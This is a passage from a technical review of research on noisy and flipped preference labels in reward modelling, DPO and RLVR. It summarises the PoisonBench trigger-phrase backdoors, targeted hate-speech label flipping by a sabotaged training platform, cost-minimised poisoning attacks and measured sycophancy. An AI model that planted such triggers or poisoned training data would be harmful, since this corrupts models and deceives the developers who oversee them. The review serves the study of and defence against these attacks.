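In the same results, the uncorrected reward model had an R² (the share of variation it explained) of 0.65 on safety and −0.19 on helpfulness. The figures imply that about nine in ten HelpSteer labels were on the same side, so there was little variation to explain and even modest errors pushed R² below zero. The gap is therefore weak evidence that performance collapsed on helpfulness alone.

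### A reward model that kept its safety score

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report what appears to be striking resilience to wrong labels. They trained Llama-3.1-8B as a reward model on HelpSteer2, in which annotators compare two responses on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. They replaced a share of these ratings with random draws from the scale, then tested the reward model on RewardBench, a ranking test.

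| Ratings replaced | Preferences reversed | Turned into ties | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 94.1 | 72.8 | 89.7 | 80.4 |
| 25% | 11% | 4% | 93.0 | 67.8 | 88.5 | 72.2 |
| 50% | 21% | 7% | 89.4 | 63.6 | 87.8 | 61.9 |
| 75% | 32% | 11% | 87.2 | 54.8 | 74.3 | 72.4 |
| 100% | 43% | 14% | 54.2 | 44.1 | 48.0 | 66.8 |

Replacing 50% of the ratings with random ones reverses only about 21% of the preferences and turns another 7% into ties. This is because a random draw from seven values lands on the original side of the scale three times in seven, on the opposite side three times in seven, and on zero once in seven, so the share reversed is half of three sevenths. Among the ratings that still favour one response, about 23% are wrong. At that noise rate, the 1 − 2ε factor leaves the better response with a little over half of its original lead,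 so a small drop in the safety score is unsurprising.

The apparent contrast with reasoning is weak evidence because each setting had a single run with the same random seed, and the reasoning score recovered from 61.9 to 72.4 as the noise increased. Even with entirely random ratings, which gave the model nothing to learn, the score was 66.8, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

A second experiment in the paper shows roughly how much these scores vary. Afsharrad and colleagues moved some or all of the ratings one step up or down the scale, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but can never reverse it. Across four such runs, the reasoning score ranged from 72.6 to 88.1 and the safety score from 85.0 to 89.5. The two-point fall in safety at 50% replacement is well within this variation, and the 18-point fall in reasoning isn't far outside it. The choice of training loss affected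 safety much more than either change to the ratings. With the original ratings, safety scores ranged from 68.9 to 89.7 across the four loss functions that had already been proposed or that performed best in the paper's tests.

On RM-Bench, another test of reward models, replacing half of the ratings lowered the safety score moderately, from 87.3 to 82.6, and the chat score from 66.9 to 63.3. The maths and code scores barely changed, but they had little room to fall. Even with clean ratings they were only 55.8 and 51.5, not much better than guessing.

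Safety may hold up well in these tests because a refusal is easy to tell apart from a harmful answer. This would fit Im and Li's theorem about well-separated responses, although the safety-related trait was the more fragile of the two they tested. A reward model's safety score, like any ranking score, is weak evidence of how a language model trained on the same labels would answer a jailbreak prompt.

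### Attacking one quality at a time

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, compared qualities more directly by corrupting one at a time. They used UltraFeedback, which has separate ratings for helpfulness, instruction-following, truthfulness and honesty. For each quality, they selected 3,098 pairs, or 5% of the training set, swapped the chosen and rejected responses, and added "What do you think?" to the end of the prompt. They then used DPO to train 21 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

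The added phrase acts as a trigger, so a model can learn to prefer the worse response when the phrase is present and the better one otherwise. The attack swaps only 5% of the pairs in the dataset, but it swaps every pair that contains the added phrase, which makes it closer to a complete reversal for one kind of prompt than to uniform noise.

To make the swaps hard to notice, Fu and colleagues looked for pairs whose responses differed greatly on the target quality but little in overall quality. They scored the trained models with ArmoRM, a reward model that scores each quality separately. The drops below are how many points lower, on a 100-point scale, the models scored on prompts containing the trigger than a model trained on the original data.

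| Quality attacked | Rating gap in the swapped pairs | Smallest and largest drop | Average drop over 21 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.9 | 21 to 58 | 42 |
| Instruction-following | 2.4 | 15 to 47 | 36 |
| Truthfulness | 2.3 | 2 to 20 | 12 |
| Honesty | 2.3 | 0 to 12 | 5 |

On ordinary prompts, the target score usually changed by less than two points and never by much more than three. A phrase other than the exact trigger also caused damage. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness dropped by 19 points when the prompt ended with "What are your thoughts?", compared with 48 points for the original phrase.

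A weaker attack does not seem to explain the small drops in honesty, since the swapped honesty pairs differed by 2.3 points in honesty rating and the helpfulness pairs by only 1.9 in helpfulness. Response length may partly explain why honesty fell less. In the helpfulness attack, the preferred answers were shorter than the rejected ones, averaging 163 words against 230, while in the truthfulness attack they were longer, at 205 words against 155. If ArmoRM tends to score longer answers higher, it would exaggerate the drop from the helpfulness attack and hide some of the drop from the truthfulness attack.

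A larger problem is that ArmoRM scored honesty and truthfulness without checking any facts. It predicts how a response would be rated, and its scores for different qualities may not be comparable. The two responses in each selected pair were also close in overall quality, so a less honest response was probably better in some other way, such as being more useful or following the instructions more closely. A model that learned to write fluent, helpful falsehoods could keep a high honesty score.

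Truthfulness fell even by this measure in another experiment, in which Fu and colleagues used the year as a trigger. Clean prompts mentioned 2022 or 2023, and the corrupted 3% mentioned 2024 or 2025. In Llama-3-8B, helpfulness fell from about 63 on the clean years to 27 on the corrupted ones, while truthfulness fell from 71 to between 58 and 62. The effect spread to 2026 and 2027, which did not appear in training, and truthfulness on those years dropped to about 53.

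### Helpfulness against harmlessness

UltraFeedback has no harmlessness rating, so Fu and colleagues repeated the attack on HH-RLHF, using Llama-2-7B and five training losses. IPO, SimPO and SLiC-HF are alternatives to DPO's loss, and rDPO corrects for random flips at a known rate. They again used ArmoRM for scoring. The last two columns give the size of the change on prompts without the trigger, but not its direction.

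| Training loss | Helpfulness drop, with trigger | Harmlessness drop, with trigger | Helpfulness change, no trigger | Harmlessness change, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.2 | 22.7 | 12.3 | 0.7 |
| IPO | 29.5 | 15.9 | 21.4 | 1.9 |
| rDPO | 37.7 | 19.4 | 8.9 | 0.9 |
| SimPO | 32.9 | 22.2 | 8.5 | 0.1 |
| SLiC-HF | 37.3 | 19.6 | 9.0 | 0.3 |

Harmlessness fell less than helpfulness under every loss, but its drop of 16 to 23 points is still serious. Only the attack on helpfulness had much effect on prompts without the trigger. IPO looks the most robust on prompts with the trigger, but it also had the largest changes on prompts without it. The correction in rDPO hardly helped, which is understandable because it assumes random label flips, and these followed a pattern.

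One experiment in *PoisonBench* compares helpfulness and harmlessness without using ArmoRM. An AI model rewrote the chosen responses in 3% of HH-RLHF pairs to mention Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or immigration, while the preference labels stayed the same. The trained models then responded to prompts containing the trigger, and GPT-4o-mini compared their responses with the dataset's original chosen responses, once for each quality.

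Averaged over the four topics, Llama-3-8B's win rate fell from 71% to 53% on helpfulness and from 56% to 49% on harmlessness. Qwen-1.5-14B's fell from 58% to 38% on helpfulness and from 63% to 45% on harmlessness. Phi-2, a smaller model that rarely learned to mention the topics, improved slightly on both. Harmlessness suffered less than helpfulness in Llama and about as much in Qwen. Because both scores came from the same judge and the same models, the comparison is fairer than most, though it tests a different kind of corruption.

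### Was honesty taught in the first place?

Honesty would also appear robust to wrong labels if preference training had taught the model little honesty in the first place. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, give good reason to suspect this for HH-RLHF, although they did not flip any labels. They fine-tuned three Pythia models and Llama-7B on the chosen responses in about 100,000 pairs, then continued training with either DPO or reinforcement learning from a reward model. They tested the models on several aspects of trustworthiness at each stage.

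Li and colleagues measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA's 817 multiple-choice questions, which test factual accuracy, unlike ArmoRM's ratings. Accuracy fell by a quarter on average over the whole training process, mostly during supervised fine-tuning. If ordinary training on HH-RLHF lowers TruthfulQA accuracy, flipping some of the preference labels cannot remove a gain in truthfulness, because there was none, so a steady score after the flips would not show that honesty is robust.

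Their toxicity results illustrate the same point. Preference training made almost no difference to how often the models produced toxic text, because the chosen and rejected responses differed little in toxicity. An automatic detector gave the chosen responses an average toxicity of 0.13 and the rejected ones 0.18, and it rated 5.7% of the chosen responses and 8.6% of the rejected ones as highly toxic. The labels therefore provided only a weak training signal about toxicity. Measured harmlessness depends much more on the labels when a test checks whether the model refuses dangerous requests, as in the PKU-SafeRLHF experiments, than when it counts offensive words.

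Li and colleagues' ethics test is a poor guide to how much harmlessness the models learned from the preference labels, because a model could get a perfect score by always answering yes. They described only wrongful actions to the models and asked whether each was against human morality. The share that the models wrongly excused fell from 56.8% to 38.3% after reinforcement learning and to 40.3% after DPO. On another test, the same models' rate of agreement with stereotypes about demographic groups rose from below 40% to above 80%. A growing tendency to say yes would explain both results, and Li and colleagues suggest that training on helpfulness made the models more inclined to agree with users.

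UltraFeedback's labels, by contrast, do contain information about honesty. Its chosen responses average 4.63 for honesty and its rejected ones 3.67, a gap about three quarters as large as the one for helpfulness. So a lack of information in the labels can't fully explain why the attacks lowered helpfulness by 42 points and honesty by only five. Honesty may have been harder to learn from these pairs, or ArmoRM may have failed to detect when the models became less honest.

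In *PoisonBench*, the average drop in honesty grew with model size, from 2.3 points for models with up to 4 billion parameters to 6.4 for those with roughly 6 to 9 billion and 7.7 for the three with more than 12 billion. Helpfulness dropped by 38, 43 and 50 points, a much smaller relative increase. Larger models may be better at learning what distinguishes an honest response from a dishonest one, and therefore also better at learning the wrong preference from swapped labels. But the models come from several families, and only three are in the largest group, so the trend could have other causes.

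Wrong preference labels could also harm honesty through supervised fine-tuning, a route most of these experiments don't test. Developers often fine-tune on the chosen responses before DPO. Li and colleagues did this, and fine-tuning affected their TruthfulQA results more than DPO did. If the labels are wrong, this stage trains the model to imitate the worse responses. Fu and colleagues swapped labels only in the preference training data, so the small drops in honesty they found don't include this effect.

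## Do capability benchmarks move when preference labels are wrong?

Capability benchmark scores probably change little when a minority of preference labels are wrong, because preference training raises most of these scores only slightly. Reversing every label has a less predictable effect. It lowered scores by about a point per benchmark in one experiment and lowered MMLU by 18 points in another. Wrong labels do more consistent damage when they are the reference answers to maths or coding problems, because the model learns the tested skill directly from them.

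### What flipped labels could take away

A language model learns most of its facts in pretraining, from far more text than any preference dataset contains. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared 13-billion-parameter models trained with DPO on 14 preference datasets and found that their factuality scores were all within a point of one another. Truthfulness and instruction-following improved most.

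A formula for the model that minimises DPO's loss helps to explain this. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) derives it without the Bradley-Terry assumption, treating the chosen and rejected responses as independent draws:

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here π_w and π_l are the probabilities that response y appears as the chosen and as the rejected response to prompt x. Training makes a response more likely only if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. If the same facts appear equally often in both groups, training on the labels should not change what the model knows, even if they are all reversed. Flipping labels uniformly at random moves the ratio π_w/π_l toward 1, and at 50% noise the ideal solution is the reference model, with its knowledge intact. Reversing every label inverts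 the ratio, so benchmark scores can fall below their starting point.

How far scattered flips could lower a benchmark score therefore depends on how much DPO had raised it. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues trained two fine-tuned models on several public preference datasets with identical settings (*When Data is the Algorithm*, 2025). The table shows their results with TuluDPO, a general-purpose dataset. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and WinoGrande tests common sense.

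| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B before DPO | After DPO | Gain | Gain for Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 62.3 | 63.5 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 76.4 | 75.3 | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 76.2 | 79.5 | +3.3 | +5.6 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 12.1 | 22.7 | +10.6 | +6.9 |
| HumanEval (code) | 57.9 | 67.2 | +9.3 | +7.8 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 72.5 | 80.4 | +7.9 | +10.0 |
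| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.8 | +9.9 | +2.8 |

Wrong preference labels could lower MMLU scores by about one point at most, but maths and code scores could fall considerably more. Maths problems make up 17% of TuluDPO, so some of its labels are relevant to mathematical skill.

These gains came from labels that were already noisy. A separate reward model agreed with only 70 to 80% of the labels in TuluDPO and three other datasets, yet DPO on each of the four raised both models' GSM8K and MATH scores. Math scores can evidently improve despite ordinary levels of disagreement, though better labels might have produced larger gains. Djuhera and colleagues also built a filtered mixture that was 30% smaller than TuluDPO and did better on key benchmarks. Their filter removed redundant pairs and poor prompts as well as doubtful labels, so the improvement can't be credited to the labels alone.

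### Experiments that reversed the labels

No published experiment seems to have flipped a known share of preference labels and then reported MMLU or GSM8K alongside a safety or honesty score. Studies that flip some of the labels, such as Luo and colleagues' and *When Human Preferences Flip*, tend to report only win rates and preference accuracy. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) comes close. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered plain DPO's result by 8.7% on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's responses with a reference model's. The paper also reports DPO's safety rate (76.2%) and GSM8K accuracy (58.3%), but apparently only for training without flips.

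Reversing every label comes closer to a direct test. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) collected responses to 50,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained the larger model with DPO to prefer its own responses over the smaller model's, then repeated the training with every label reversed. The reversed model's MMLU score below is inferred from its average over eight benchmarks.

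| Training | MMLU | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 43.0 | 83.7 | 81.6 | 78.2 | 55.1 | 24.9 |
| DPO, larger model's responses chosen | 72.0 | 43.5 | 84.2 | 82.2 | 80.0 | 55.6 | 25.7 |
| DPO, smaller model's responses chosen | about 71 | 42.3 | 83.4 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 54.6 | 22.9 |

Reversing the labels lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 2.8 points, about a ninth, and the GSM8K score by 0.8 points, about a hundredth. The GSM8K difference could be due to chance, since the test has only 1,319 questions. The model trained on reversed labels did slightly better on the eighth benchmark, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

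One would expect this pattern if judged quality is more sensitive to wrong labels than capability is, but the experiment was mild. DPO with the intended labels had improved most scores by less than a point, so the labels carried little information to reverse. Geng and colleagues also used model size as a stand-in for quality, and the smaller model must sometimes have written the better response. They did not test harmlessness.

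Another of their experiments shows that reversed labels can greatly change a feature that consistently differs between the two responses in each pair. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response. Training it to prefer three headings over two raised the number to 81, and training it with the labels reversed lowered the number to 1.1.

Reversing the labels did much more damage to capability in a study by Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on pairs of responses in which one model wrote every chosen response and another wrote every rejected one. For six pairs of models, they also ran the training with the two models' roles swapped. The OLMo model scored 56.3% on MMLU before DPO.

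| Stronger / weaker model | MMLU, stronger chosen | MMLU, weaker chosen | Unreadable answers, weaker chosen | Accuracy on the readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B / Qwen3-0.6B | 57.7% | 39.3% | 21% | 50% |
| Qwen3-14B / Qwen3-0.6B | 57.6% | 27.9% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B / Qwen3-0.6B | 57.6% | 41.4% | 11% | 47% |
| Qwen3-14B / Qwen3-4B | 57.5% | 53.7% | 7% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B / Llama-3.2-1B | 57.3% | 53.8% | 5% | 57% |
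| OLMo-2-32B / OLMo-2-7B | 57.6% | 55.2% | 4% | 58% |

Blank and colleagues allowed only 16 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer and counted a response as wrong if it contained no recognisable letter. Many of the unreadable answers were too wordy and ran out of space, which explains nearly all of the loss in the last three rows. In the first three rows, accuracy on the readable answers also fell, by 7 to 11 points from its level before DPO, so wordiness doesn't explain all of the loss there.

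Preferring Llama-3.2-1B's responses did far less harm than preferring Qwen3-0.6B's, even though Llama-3.2-1B has a lower MMLU score (37.7% against 41.6%). A lack of knowledge in the newly chosen responses therefore does not explain the difference. The OLMo model probably learned something about how Qwen3-0.6B writes that interfered with answering questions.

Honesty moved in the opposite direction from MMLU. Blank and colleagues measured sycophantic agreement, the share of cases in which a model abandons a correct factual answer after the user objects. The rate was 12.5% before DPO. Training the model to prefer Qwen3-32B's responses over Qwen3-0.6B's raised the rate to 38.1%, while MMLU rose by a point. Training on the reversed labels lowered it to 0.6%, while MMLU collapsed. The reversed model was still hardly honest, since it gave in 82% of the time when the objection named a particular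 wrong option.

### Changing the data without flipping labels

Experiments that vary response quality suggest which scores are most sensitive. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the worst response always rejected. Raising the chosen response from second-worst to best increased the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5, TruthfulQA from 56.1 to 62.2, MMLU from 61.4 to 64.8 and GSM8K from 79.3 to 80.4. Every label agreed with the reward model's ranking, so these figures don't measure the effect of flipped labels. Like choosing a lower-ranked response, flipping a label puts a worse response in the chosen position, but it also reverses the direction of training.

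Supervised fine-tuning on poor responses can do more harm than DPO on the same data. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback pairs whose responses all came from weaker models. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered its MMLU score from 71.8 to 65.7 and its AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.9 to 8.9, while DPO on the same pairs raised both slightly. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found a similar contrast in mathematical reasoning, where fine-tuning on a weaker model's solutions hurt performance but DPO on pairs of them improved it. Wrong labels might therefore reduce capability more during fine-tuning on the chosen responses than during DPO.

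*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that capability scores can fail to reflect a safety problem. It trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to compare ways of building preference pairs. In some datasets, the model being trained wrote both responses and a reward model picked the better one. In others, GPT-4o or another stronger model wrote the chosen response, and the model being trained wrote the rejected one.

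For each model, the average score on five general benchmarks was nearly the same whatever the source of the preference pairs: 0.56 to 0.58 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.50 to 0.51 for Mistral-7B-v0.3 and 0.63 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Safety varied widely. Wang and colleagues measured it by giving the models 100 adversarial requests and counting the responses that GPT-4o rated as most harmful. Models trained on their own responses were consistently the safest, and those trained to prefer a stronger model's responses were among the least safe. The training loss of the latter fell almost to zero within a few steps, which suggests that they had learned to recognise the stronger model's style instead of what made a response safe.

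Wang and colleagues trained separate models for the two tests, using UltraFeedback prompts for the general benchmarks and safety prompts for the adversarial requests, so they did not show a single model keeping its general scores while becoming unsafe. They also did not flip any labels.

Their averages also hide some large changes. With GPT-4o's responses as the chosen ones, Mistral scored 0.37 on MMLU, which measures knowledge, compared with 0.47 for the original dataset. Its TruthfulQA score was 0.50 instead of 0.39. The two differences nearly cancelled, so the average moved by only 0.01.

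A model can become much more harmful while keeping most of its capability. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) weakened the safeguards of 21 open-weight models by altering their weights or internal representations, without using flipped preference labels. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 and looked for each model's most harmful result in which MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had fallen by no more than 10% of its original value. All 21 models scored above 0.74. Because the search was limited to results with stable MMLU-Pro scores, this shows that the combination is possible, not that it is typical. Some models lost much more capability when they removed the limit. When MMLU-Pro did fall by 10% or more, scores on tests of instruction-following, conversation, maths and coding usually fell by at least as much.

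### When the labels are answers to problems

Developers now teach much of a model's mathematical and coding skill through reinforcement learning with checkable answers. A program gives each of the model's attempts at a problem a reward of 1 if the final answer matches a stored reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. The usual algorithm, GRPO, samples several attempts at each problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. A wrong label here is a wrong reference answer, so correct attempts get no reward and any attempt that makes the same mistake gets one.

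*Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) reported that training some models on entirely incorrect reference answers raised their accuracy by up to 24 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and came within 5% of training on correct ones. Even rewards assigned at random raised some models' scores. Shao and colleagues proposed that the training had brought out reasoning habits the models already had from pretraining. The gains often did not appear in other model families.

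Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the result for incorrect answers. They checked 20 of the supposedly wrong reference answers and eight were right, usually because the problem had several valid answers or the program failed to recognise an equivalent form. A fuller check removed 16% of the dataset. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the remaining, truly wrong answers scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on clean data, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on other competition problems.

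The model trained on wrong answers did about as well as one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, so much of the apparent benefit of wrong answers came from learning the expected format. Zhu and Kang also tried random integers as reference answers, which left the model 7 to 28 points worse than before training. This is consistent with Shao and colleagues' finding about random rewards, because using a random integer as the reference still rewards particular wrong answers, whereas a reward decided by a coin toss doesn't depend on the answer.

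Zhu and Kang found no noise level below which the errors were harmless. The loss in accuracy grew from 1.5% with 10% wrong answers to 9.8% with 100%, although chance could easily produce a difference of 1.5 points on a test the size of MATH-500. Natural errors did similar damage. They corrected 372 of the reference answers in a sample of 600 database-query problems, and five models trained on the original answers were 5 to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

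Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They replaced a share of the reference answers with the wrong answer that the model gave most often. Most models did nearly as well with 30% wrong answers as with none. Qwen models kept improving on maths and science with up to 70% wrong answers. Llama models deteriorated at 50% and above, as did Qwen models on unfamiliar problems about graphs.

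The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they use different standards. Rahman and colleagues count a model as tolerating noise if it still improves substantially on its starting point, while Zhu and Kang measure how far it falls short of a model trained on clean data. Zhu and Kang's model still beat its starting point when it had one attempt per problem, even when none of the reference answers used in training were correct. Some of the answers that Rahman and colleagues treated as wrong may also have been right. If the share were the same 16%, their 70% noise would be about 59%.

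Pretraining explains much of the difference between models. Qwen's maths models had been trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text, and their written reasoning supported their final answers more often than Llama's did. Llama's training reward rose almost as quickly with wrong reference answers as with right ones, a sign that it was memorising the answers. Rahman and colleagues tested this explanation by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text and then fine-tuning it on worked reasoning. The resulting model could improve even when 70% of the reference answers were wrong, whereas the standard instruction-tuned version could not.

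Flipped preference labels all favour the worse response, whereas wrong answers to different problems have little in common. This may be why performance in Zhu and Kang's experiments fell steadily as the share of wrong answers grew, with no sudden drop at 50%.

### Which benchmarks could reveal wrong preference labels?

The gains from TuluDPO allow a rough estimate of how scattered flips would affect each benchmark. Flipping 20% of the labels reduces DPO's average initial push by 40%. If the gains shrank by the same proportion, Llama would score half a point lower on MMLU than without the flips, 4.2 points lower on MATH, 4.0 on TruthfulQA, 3.7 on HumanEval and 3.2 on IFEval. The true losses would probably be smaller, because the first flips usually reduce the gains by less than this. MMLU has about 14,000 questions and so a standard error of 0.4 points, which makes even this pessimistic estimate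 of its loss hard to distinguish from chance.

MMLU is therefore unlikely to reveal errors that affect only some of the labels, though it can expose some cases where every label is reversed, especially if developers also record how many answers are unreadable. Maths and code tests could reveal wrong labels on maths and code pairs. IFEval is probably the most useful of these benchmarks for detecting errors spread across a general dataset, since Djuhera and colleagues' two models gained 7.9 and 10.0 points on it. TruthfulQA is less dependable because the two models' gains on it differed so much. None of these tests is likely to detect flipped labels if they are confined to harmlessness pairs.

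Even with a sensitive benchmark, developers need a comparison with a model trained on trusted labels to see the effect of wrong ones. In the estimate above, Llama's MATH score would still rise from 12.1 to about 18.4 with a fifth of the labels flipped. A developer who saw only those two scores would conclude that training had gone well.

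## Does it matter which labels are wrong?

At the same overall noise rate, a model's behaviour on one subject can stay almost unchanged or reverse, depending on which pairs are mislabelled.

### One noise rate, two outcomes

Suppose a developer has 100,000 preference pairs, of which 5,000 concern harmlessness. Uniform noise at 5% flips about 5,000 labels, only about 250 of them on harmlessness pairs. With ε = 0.05, the factor 1 − 2ε is 0.9, so every kind of pair keeps 90% of its signal and the model still learns to prefer harmless responses.

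If a software error reverses the labels on only the 5,000 harmlessness pairs, the overall noise rate is again 5%, and the other 95,000 pairs keep their full signal. But on the harmlessness pairs, ε is 100% and 1 − 2ε is −1, so training favours the harmful response as strongly as correct labels would have favoured the harmless one.

| Error | Labels flipped | Overall noise rate | Signal on harmlessness pairs | Signal on other pairs |
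|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 5,000 | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| All harmlessness labels reversed | 5,000 | 5% | −100% | 100% |
| Half of the harmlessness labels flipped | 2,500 | 2.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Uniform noise | 50,000 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The overall rate of wrong labels determines only the average signal, which is 0.9 in both of the first two rows (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 in the second). Removing the dataset's signal about harmlessness takes 50,000 flipped labels if the errors are uniform, but 2,500 can be enough if they are concentrated.

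The developer would face the same problem if some labels were already wrong. If a quarter of all labels were wrong before the reversal, three quarters of the harmlessness labels would be wrong after it, and their signal would go from 50% to −50%. The overall noise rate would rise from 25% to 27.5%, the same as after 5% uniform flips.

Such an error can happen by accident. A developer might merge several datasets without noticing that one stores the rejected response in the column the others use for the chosen one. A script might read a rating scale backwards, which is an easy mistake with harm ratings because a high score marks a bad response, while on a helpfulness scale it marks a good one. Or a supplier might change whether 0 or 1 stands for the first response. Each of these mistakes affects a whole data source, and a source often specialises in one kind of pair.

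In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) studied sabotage that produces a similar kind of error. Their training software picked out the preference pairs containing hate speech, a quarter of 6,192 pairs from HH-RLHF, and flipped only those. Flipping all of them lowered the accuracy of a DistilBERT reward model on HH-RLHF test pairs from 65.7% to 59.1%, and that of a GPT-2 reward model from 66.7% to 63.4%. A developer could easily blame the second drop on a poor training run. But on a separate collection of texts related to hate speech, the corrupted reward models generally gave higher scores than the clean ones did.

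Entezami and Naseh then used the reward models to train GPT-2 in three sizes. Responses from the models trained on corrupted rewards generally got lower scores from a clean reward model, especially when every hate-speech label had been wrong, but the pattern varied between models. The largest GPT-2 model had only 762 million parameters, and no human raters checked the responses, so this is weak evidence about how a current model would behave.

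### What a single flip does to the gradient

Harmlessness pairs aren't all equal, though the worked example treats them as if they were. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, proved a result that helps to explain why. The result applies to DPO on a log-linear model, a simplified language model in which each response has a fixed vector of features, ψ, and training adjusts only the weights θ on those features. The log-probability of a response is θ·ψ minus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt.

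Write Δψ for the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The margin m then changes with θ at the constant rate βΔψ. With the correct label the loss is −log σ(m), and with the flipped label it is −log σ(−m), so the two gradients and their difference are

$$\nabla_\theta\,[-\log\sigma(m)] = -\sigma(-m)\,\beta\,\Delta\psi, \qquad \nabla_\theta\,[-\log\sigma(-m)] = \sigma(m)\,\beta\,\Delta\psi$$

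$$\text{shift caused by the flip} = [\sigma(m)+\sigma(-m)]\,\beta\,\Delta\psi = \beta\,\Delta\psi$$

The last step holds because σ(m) and σ(−m) always add up to 1. Flipping one label therefore changes the gradient by a vector that doesn't depend on the current parameters, so the change is the same throughout training.

As the model learns the right preference, a wrong label's effect on the model grows, but the effect the correct label would have had shrinks by the same amount.

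The shift is constant for any one pair but differs greatly between pairs. Its length depends on how far apart the two responses are in their features, so flipping the label on a pair of near-duplicates has almost no effect. Shifts from different flips add as vectors, so their total also depends on their directions. The sum of 5,000 equally long shifts is 5,000 times as long as one shift if they all point the same way, but only about 71 times as long if they are all at right angles to one another.

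Yang and colleagues turned this into a limit on what a given number of flips can do. If K flips each cause a shift no longer than B, and no two shifts have a cosine similarity above μ, then the total shift is at most

$$B\,\sqrt{K + \mu K(K-1)}$$

For 5,000 flips, the limit is 71B when μ is 0, about 1,580B when μ is 0.1 and 5,000B when μ is 1. So when there are many flips, even a slight tendency to point the same way raises the limit a great deal. Flips of harmlessness pairs probably have this tendency, because many of those pairs contrast a refusal with a dangerous answer. Uniform flips also add up, but they oppose everything the model learns from the dataset proportionally, so the shift isn't all concentrated on one behavior.

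The same reasoning gives a minimum number of flips for steering a model to a particular behaviour. Yang and colleagues scale the features so that each flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. For training to settle on the target behaviour, the flips must cancel g, the gradient that the correct labels would produce in a model that already behaved that way. This takes at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips, so the minimum is higher when the correct labels push the model more strongly away from the behaviour.

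In a neural network, the two pushes still add up in the same way, but the fixed difference in features becomes a difference between two gradients, which changes as the network learns. A pair that matters a lot early in training may matter little later, and the guarantees for the log-linear model no longer apply. Yang and colleagues used fixed features in their tests. In one test, they planted seven flips among 50 pairs from SHP, and their algorithms recovered exactly those seven. This result supports the theory in that setting, but it provides little evidence about harm because the test measured only how far the model's probabilities moved.

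### Why different sets of flips can have the same effect

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) studies how few label flips can produce a given reward model. In its theory, the reward is a weighted sum of n fixed features, and the labels on all N preference pairs affect the result only through n totals, one for each feature. When N is much larger than n, many different sets of labels give the same totals and therefore the same reward model. Two datasets with different noise rates can thus train identical reward models.

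Kusaka and colleagues derived upper and lower bounds on the smallest number of flips, then tested how far they could reduce the number in practice. They started with a set of flips covering 5% of the labels, which an existing method had chosen to make responses longer, and looked for a smaller set with the same effect. For three models with 3,072 to 5,120 features, they needed 20 to 30% fewer flips on HH-RLHF and 8 to 13% fewer on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has about 74,000 pairs, less than half as many as HH-RLHF. They found no reduction on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, where the features outnumbered the training pairs for at least two of the models.

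The smaller set of flips kept most of the effect in Llama-2-7B and about half in Phi-3.5-mini. After DPO on HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7B's responses were 87% longer than those of a model trained on the original labels, compared with 108% longer for the full set of flips. For Phi-3.5-mini, the increase fell from 55% to 27%. Some loss was to be expected, because the theory assumes fixed features and these tests trained the whole model. The reduction in the number of flips was also modest. It shows that the noise rate is an imprecise guide to damage, but choosing carefully among flips that already serve the same purpose doesn't change the noise rate's order of magnitude.

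### Small corruptions that accuracy did not reveal

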